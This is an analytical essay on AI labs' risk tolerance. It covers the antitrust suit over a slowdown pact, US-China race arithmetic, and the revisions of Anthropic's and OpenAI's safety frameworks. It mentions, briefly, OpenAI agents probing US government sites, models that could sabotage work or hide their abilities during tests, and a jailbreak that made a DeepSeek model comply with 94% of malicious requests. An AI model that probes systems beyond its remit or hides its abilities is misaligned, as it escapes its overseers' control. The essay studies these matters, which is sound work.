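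David Sacks, a former Trump official, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were insincere. He dared them to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

Sacks is right that nothing prevents a company from slowing down on its own, as Huamani and Chan also observe. But a company's refusal to do so would not prove bad faith, because a leader could honestly expect a less careful rival to take its place. Such a leader still can't claim to have no choice. In Gan's simulated race, restraint by one lab achieved about a quarter as much as a rule binding all three.

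Lobbying may be a fairer test than unilateral restraint. A company that says it can accept limits only if they bind everyone should support laws that would bind everyone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that his example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or block bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. A company can oppose a particular bill because it is badly written, but repeated opposition would be hard to reconcile with a sincere wish for common rules.

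On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Many of them can justify staying in the same way their employers justify building AI, since someone less careful may take their place. Leaving has more effect if many people do it together, because experienced safety researchers are hard to replace and a company without them could hardly claim to be the responsible one. If only a few of the most worried left, the company might carry on at the same speed with fewer people inside to object.

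### The antitrust lawsuit

Sacks suspected that the companies would never slow down, but four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the rate at which they improve competing products. The consumers filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California on 18 September. They say the agreement violates section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

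The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs say no such waiver exists. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that work with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

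Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are clear. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, Felstead (2026) cautioned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Whether a pause is legal depends largely on how a court classifies the agreement. Some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge others under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

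The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about this in November. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts may excuse a loss of competition because of unrelated benefits such as safety. If courts may not, that would be a serious problem for an agreement to slow down, because its purpose is to make companies compete less on speed.

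The law therefore gives the companies a good reason to hesitate before agreeing on a common pace, but no reason to avoid slowing down independently or letting evaluators in.

### Agreements and actions since September

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By 24 September they had a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would begin work at the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the AI body as having no government oversight.

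Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted an AI safety organization backed by the government. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further. The planned organization would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face evaluation at first, so the three companies might still say they have to keep up with these rivals.

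Six companies signed a broader agreement at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

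Anthropic carried out its unilateral step fairly quickly. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, although Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and how much they mattered, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing.

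After Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic on evaluators, the company signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. This is a small example of the race to the top that Anthropic's founders hoped for, since OpenAI partly followed its rival without any law requiring it to.

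The standards body, the accord and the evaluators all deal with how companies test and supervise their models, and none limits how fast a company may improve them. OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, but it was responding to its own accident, not taking part in a joint slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that public models were still improving quickly at AI research. This doesn't prove that nobody slowed down, because models released in the autumn may reflect decisions made before September, and progress might otherwise have been even faster.

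## Competition with China as a reason to accept more risk

An agreement among the leading American companies would leave out their Chinese rivals. Amodei thinks a Chinese victory would be a disaster even if the Chinese systems stayed under their makers' control, so he treats it differently from losing to OpenAI or Google. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons from *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would run the alignment risks that American companies are preventing, and that if they avoided those risks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. A leader who believes this may accept more danger from his own AI if it makes a Chinese victory less likely.

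### Weighing two catastrophes

Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of an AI catastrophe and a 10% risk that China comes to dominate the world, while slowing down carries risks of 12% and 40%. A leader who considers Chinese domination half as bad as an AI catastrophe gives it half the weight. The expected harm is then 25 (20 + 5) from racing and 32 (12 + 20) from slowing down, so the leader races.

If the United States has a longer lead, slowing down might raise the chance of Chinese domination from 10% to only 14%. Slowing down then scores 19 (12 + 7), so the same leader slows down.

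The most extra risk of an AI catastrophe that this leader will accept in order to race is

v × (r_slow − r_fast)

where v is how bad a Chinese victory is compared with an AI catastrophe, and the two values of r are the chances of that victory if the United States slows down or races. With the short lead, the limit is 15 percentage points. With the long lead, it is two.

The leader's values are the same in both cases, but their tolerance moves between two and 15 points depending on the state of the race, so it is not a risk target. An outsider who knew v could still predict what the leader would do. When the lead is short, small differences in v matter a great deal. If the leader thought Chinese domination was as bad as an AI catastrophe, the limit would be 30 points, and the leader would accept racing at a total AI risk of up to 42%. Amodei has called a Chinese lead a "grave danger", which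 is consistent with almost any value of v.

### Limits measured in months

In February 2025 Amodei described much the same trade-off to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology. He said that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, the United States would have to worry both that the Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would dominate it, a dilemma with "no options".

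He acknowledged that keeping the United States ahead was in tension with being careful, but said export controls on chips eased the tension. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its adversary back. In the formula, controls reduce the chance that slowing down hands China the lead, so a cautious leader has less reason to race. Chhabra (2025) made the same case for Anthropic before a Senate committee, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

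Amodei was more pessimistic in January 2026. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that Amodei described AI as an existential risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* but thought it fundamentally impossible to slow, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. According to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei and Hassabis were willing to slow down somewhat if Chinese firms agreed, a position they took at Davos the same month.

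That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that present "unacceptable risks" of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He based this proposal on the FAA but, unlike the FAA, gave no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk.

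Amodei's September essay set a limit on caution rather than on risk. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. He argued that if the companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

In a parenthesis in his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the closest he has come to naming a level of risk he would not accept even to beat China. Taken literally, the commitment would apply even if China carried on. But it depends on Anthropic coming to believe that safe AI is impossible, which is a much weaker limit than a maximum probability of disaster. The year before, he had put the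 chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Anthropic had not stopped.

On 6 December, less than a week after that essay, he wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a global, verifiable pause. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of such a pause "very low" and adding that "we should try". According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), he thought a worldwide slowdown, with curbs on development in both the democracies and China, was more realistic.

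It is less clear how far the other leaders share this reasoning. Altman and Musk welcomed the September essay, but that is weak evidence that either accepts the essay's limit on slowing down or would weigh a Chinese victory as Amodei does. Hassabis's condition at Davos also concerned what Chinese companies would do, but he gave no figure for the risk he would accept if they refused.

### The size of the American lead

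Hassabis estimated in January 2026 that Chinese developers were about six months behind. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the best American systems "at least several months ahead" but called such estimates uncertain. The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

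Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a six-month lead doesn't give him that much time. By his own rule, American companies could not take an extra year without falling behind unless China slowed down too or their lead grew. In its paper, Anthropic aims for a lead of 12–24 months, which it hopes to secure through tighter export controls and by stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

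The delays Anthropic has announced are much shorter. On 30 November Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026). His 2025 example used a quarter of the lead for safety, and a quarter of six months is about six weeks. The match may be a coincidence, since he attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment. Still, a delay of that length uses up little of even a short lead.

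If the size of the lead over China determines how much risk a leader will accept, he should become more cautious when the lead grows. Amodei became much more cautious between January and September, when he went from calling a slowdown impossible to calling for one, but the published estimates don't show that the lead had grown. The reasons he gave were AI's recent acceleration and the Hugging Face attack. Both were evidence of greater risk, and a developer with a risk target would also have slowed down in response. But Amodei thought the lead limited how far a slowdown could go, whereas a developer with a risk target would keep slowing until the risk was acceptable.

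Hassabis and Anthropic also compete with the companies they are assessing, and Anthropic published its estimate in a paper arguing for tighter controls on those companies. The test would be much better with an independent measure of the gap, taken the same way each time.

### The Trump–Xi summit

Signs of cooperation from China should also make American leaders more cautious, because slowing down is less dangerous if the rival might slow down too. The clearest sign came at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November. They did not agree to slow AI development. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments, although the White House called AI "Super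 Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

Trump soon ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he added. Amodei argues the opposite, that a large lead would let the United States slow down without falling behind. Trump's position makes sense if he sees little danger to weigh against keeping the lead, and Condon reports that he considers fears about AI overblown.

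OpenAI paused training of its latest models that same week, but because of how its own agents had behaved on government websites. In November, Amodei praised the incident channel in a footnote and continued to support export controls. He had told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. Shultz complains that Amodei would concede nothing more.

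The summit had no visible effect on the risk that Amodei would accept. This is weak evidence against the idea that China drives his tolerance, because a hotline barely changes the chance that China would pull ahead during an American slowdown. A verifiable limit on Chinese training would be a much better test, but it would be hard to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's explanation that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

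### Whether the race is partly self-made

Some critics doubt that slowing down would give China the lead. *America First* starts from the premise that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore control the pace of AI development alone. Anthropic's own paper lends this idea some support, because it attributes Chinese companies' ability to stay close to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If they depend on distillation, an American slowdown would also slow them, because they would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more narrowly that ordinary safety rules would not make the United States lose the race and that its advantage in computing power matters more.

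The reply is that followers who copy can still catch up. Anthropic says Chinese labs have world-class talent, which would let them continue on their own after catching up. These labs also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. A Chinese developer could therefore cause a catastrophe even while behind the leader. Anthropic concedes that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese models than the leading closed ones, but it expects cheap Chinese systems to spread if the United States lets its lead shrink.

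Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in AI translates so directly into military domination, because even with a better model, producing drones takes minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay: Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that it would obey the Chinese state. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, a Chinese victory is just another way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and the United States gains little by building them first.

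Racing may also create dangers that the two-catastrophe argument leaves out. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. If so, a longer lead could raise the risk of war even as it gave American companies more time to work on safety.

The charge that AI leaders are creating the race themselves is strongest when it concerns diplomacy. AI Impacts asks what would prevent Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to pause, and whether any of them has tried talking to China's leader. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". If leaders describe cooperation as nearly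 hopeless, fewer people will attempt it, and its failure will then seem to prove them right. But friendlier language would not remove the difficulty of verifying an agreement or give either government a reason to accept second place.

### What Chinese officials and developers say

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also expects China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and argues that the United States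 must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Export controls may therefore allow more time for safety work while making it harder to get China to agree to slow down.

Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). His position is more cautious than Trump's, but no more specific than American leaders' statements about how much risk is acceptable.

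Anthropic argues that Chinese companies are less careful in practice. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about misuse, but they are weaker evidence that Chinese developers would knowingly accept a higher risk of catastrophe, since a company may neglect a danger because it doesn't believe in it.

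At least one Chinese developer reasons much as his American counterparts do. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level software at DeepSeek, expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was writing about his livelihood, not human extinction. But he also wants advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems.

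## What companies' safety frameworks say about acceptable risk

Amodei's willingness to slow down has varied with the state of the race against China. A safety framework should be a more stable guide to how much risk a company accepts, because the company writes much of it before it has a particular model to release, publishes it, and has to explain any change in public. If leaders had a risk target, the framework would be the natural place to state it.

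Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to manage catastrophic risk, but neither states the maximum probability of catastrophe it will accept.

### How the companies define acceptable risk

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

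| Policy | Harm covered | Test for going ahead | Who decides | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Promises delay in some situations that depend on rivals, and would "strongly consider pausing" in others |
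| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee | No release at the "High" threshold; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
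| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Residual risk "within acceptable levels" | OpenAI, with advice from the same group; its Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for the EU | No release without further safeguards |

These tests leave nearly everything to the judgement of the people who apply them. Neither document gives an OpenAI executive a figure to compare with, say, a 1% risk of severe harm from a model. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer that calculates a catastrophic failure probability of one in a million per flight hour can see that its design fails the FAA's limit of one in a billion.

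OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes estimating the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI could compare these estimates with a limit. It also allows for safety margins before it accepts the remaining risk, but it doesn't publish the level from which it subtracts them. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) likewise says its new Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. A company can reasonably worry that a published limit would make rough estimates look more exact than they are, but it could allow for the uncertainty by setting a cautious limit, as engineers do when they don't know exactly how strong a material is.

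xAI's framework of August 2025 did contain numbers. To release a model, the company required it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a published test. These are limits on behaviour during tests. A model that answers 4% of dangerous requests could be nearly harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on what people can do with the answers.

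Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, until it had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this partly a test of marginal risk, since a model that offers nothing beyond what people can already get elsewhere would pass. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used "critical capability levels" and left an internal governance body to decide whether the case for a model's safety was adequate. Neither framework set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

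### Why a capability threshold is not a risk level

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Suppose 100 people a year try to use such a model for an attack, 1% of them get past the safeguards, and 5% of those succeed. The expected number of attacks is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If 1,000 people try, it is one every two years, even though the model's capability and safeguards are the same.

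Some of the thresholds have an advantage over a limit on marginal risk because they use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A company's model therefore can't look harmless just because a rival has released an equally capable one. This avoids part of the "boiling frog" problem, although rivals may still affect what the company does once its model has crossed the threshold.

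Companies can also set very different thresholds for the same danger. Both Anthropic and OpenAI worry that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer supervise it. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, so that a generation of improvement that would have taken about five months in 2024 takes four weeks. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, at which a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but it requires only stronger security at that level. OpenAI's halt, which applies at the Critical threshold, comes later than Anthropic's threshold but is more demanding on paper.

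The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing a standard and meeting it, and outsiders could not judge in advance how strict that standard would be.

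Thresholds can also miss whole categories of danger. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the policy therefore covers only specific, named things that might go wrong. OpenAI studies several other capabilities, including a model's ability to undermine its safeguards or hide its abilities during tests, but in 2025 it had no thresholds for them. Even if OpenAI published a maximum risk for each tracked category, the total risk could be higher.

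### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is the best available test of whether a company's written risk tolerance is stable, because Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023 and kept a record of the changes.

The original version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each one required. According to Williams and Freund, the safeguards were meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It never defined "acceptable" with a number, but a developer with a risk target would also pause in that situation.

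Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept that principle but loosened many of the details. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made staff put frequency ahead of quality. It dropped a rule that tests leave a sixfold buffer below a dangerous threshold, saying that nobody could predict the buffer reliably. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had decided that its original threshold for this ability was not dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

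Anthropic admitted at the time that it had not fully complied with the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The argument is plausible, but the change conveniently came eight days before Anthropic first applied the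 standard to a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the main commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Anthropic justified the withdrawal with a version of the argument about careless rivals, adding that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

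The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI be able to make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also be able to show that their own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse the models. Anthropic itself promises to fund ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

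Two new kinds of document support these plans. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal required an automated system to find at least as many weaknesses in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small because of what rivals are doing.

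Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed its commitment before it had ever made that sacrifice. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". It could have waited to see whether that situation arose, or kept the promise and specified when it would no longer be bound by it.

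The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research work, the policy's lower threshold for AI research, and that confident judgements had become more subjective than it liked. In the new policy, the corresponding threshold was the ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. However, the new policy had a separate threshold for models that could plausibly sabotage important work, and Anthropic had already agreed to write sabotage reports for its most capable models without waiting for them to cross the old threshold.

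The best defence of Anthropic is that an unconditional pause might not reduce the danger, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company no longer intends to keep. The old promise also had an exception, in a footnote to version 2.2. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The rewrite made this exception central to the policy. Anyone who had relied on the main text still had good reason to feel misled, particularly employees who had joined Anthropic because of it.

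The change is strong evidence that Anthropic does not hold to a fixed limit on total risk, but weaker evidence about whether it limits marginal risk, the risk its own models add. A company that had always refused to add more than, say, two percentage points of risk might promise to pause when it thought its own models would account for most of the risk, then withdraw the promise when it expected others to build similar models. But a company determined to reach a certain capability would also withdraw the promise once it became an obstacle.

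### Changes since the rewrite

Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the policy's first 29 months and five in the four and a half months from February to July 2026. The later changes were smaller, and not all of them loosened the policy.

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified how to measure an acceleration in AI research and stated more plainly that the company could pause even when the policy didn't require it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons broader in one respect and narrower in another. The earlier threshold covered AI that could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19,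 but the AI must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic could therefore need stronger precautions than before for one model and weaker precautions for another, so the two definitions don't correspond to a single level of risk.

Version 3.4, in July, made the threshold for automated AI research harder to reach. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of AI progress, but AI systems doing research keep it at the old rate. Under Version 3.1, this could count as doubling the pace of progress, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Under Version 3.4, it does not count, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI.

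Anthropic says that the threshold should identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace may simply continue. This is reasonable as long as the shortage lasts. If it ended, the same AI researchers could suddenly double the rate of progress, and the company would have had less warning. Raising the threshold also postpones some of Anthropic's obligations. The company must commission an outside review when a report on a model above the threshold contains significant redactions, and two of its three promises about competitors apply only to models above it.

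The same revision reduced access to complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while others see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. But it also committed to disclosing that it has made redactions in the public version. Some revisions since February make the next release easier, including the one to the research threshold, but others do not.

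Anthropic has since begun to plan limits on speed as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap included a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by that date. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He also announced voluntary first steps, which he hoped to formalise later. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes one of these steps, a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

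These plans could restore some of the force the policy lost in February, but they still don't set a maximum acceptable risk. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the dangers of AI "very small", which could mean one in a million or one in a hundred.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's policy has an appendix on what it will do in three situations, two of which concern models that have crossed its threshold for automated research:

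- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all the other companies at this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
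- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

In the appendix, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in the case that worries it most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. This applies Amodei's rule about China, that caution lasts as long as the lead does, to competitors in general.

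A company with a stable limit on marginal risk could have written almost the same appendix, since its model adds the least risk when a careless rival is about to build an equivalent one. But Anthropic doesn't specify how much added risk it would accept, so the wording fits a limit of one percentage point as well as a limit of 20. Its decision also depends on the expected benefits.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

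That last condition gives OpenAI a minimum that Anthropic's policy lacks, but the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be the more careful of the two. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent the worst cases, depending on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase. Anthropic instead plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against ordinary chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors do.

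Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A rival's actions can therefore change how much protection each of the three companies requires. This is hard to reconcile with a stable limit on total risk, which would require more care when a rival was reckless.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

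OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

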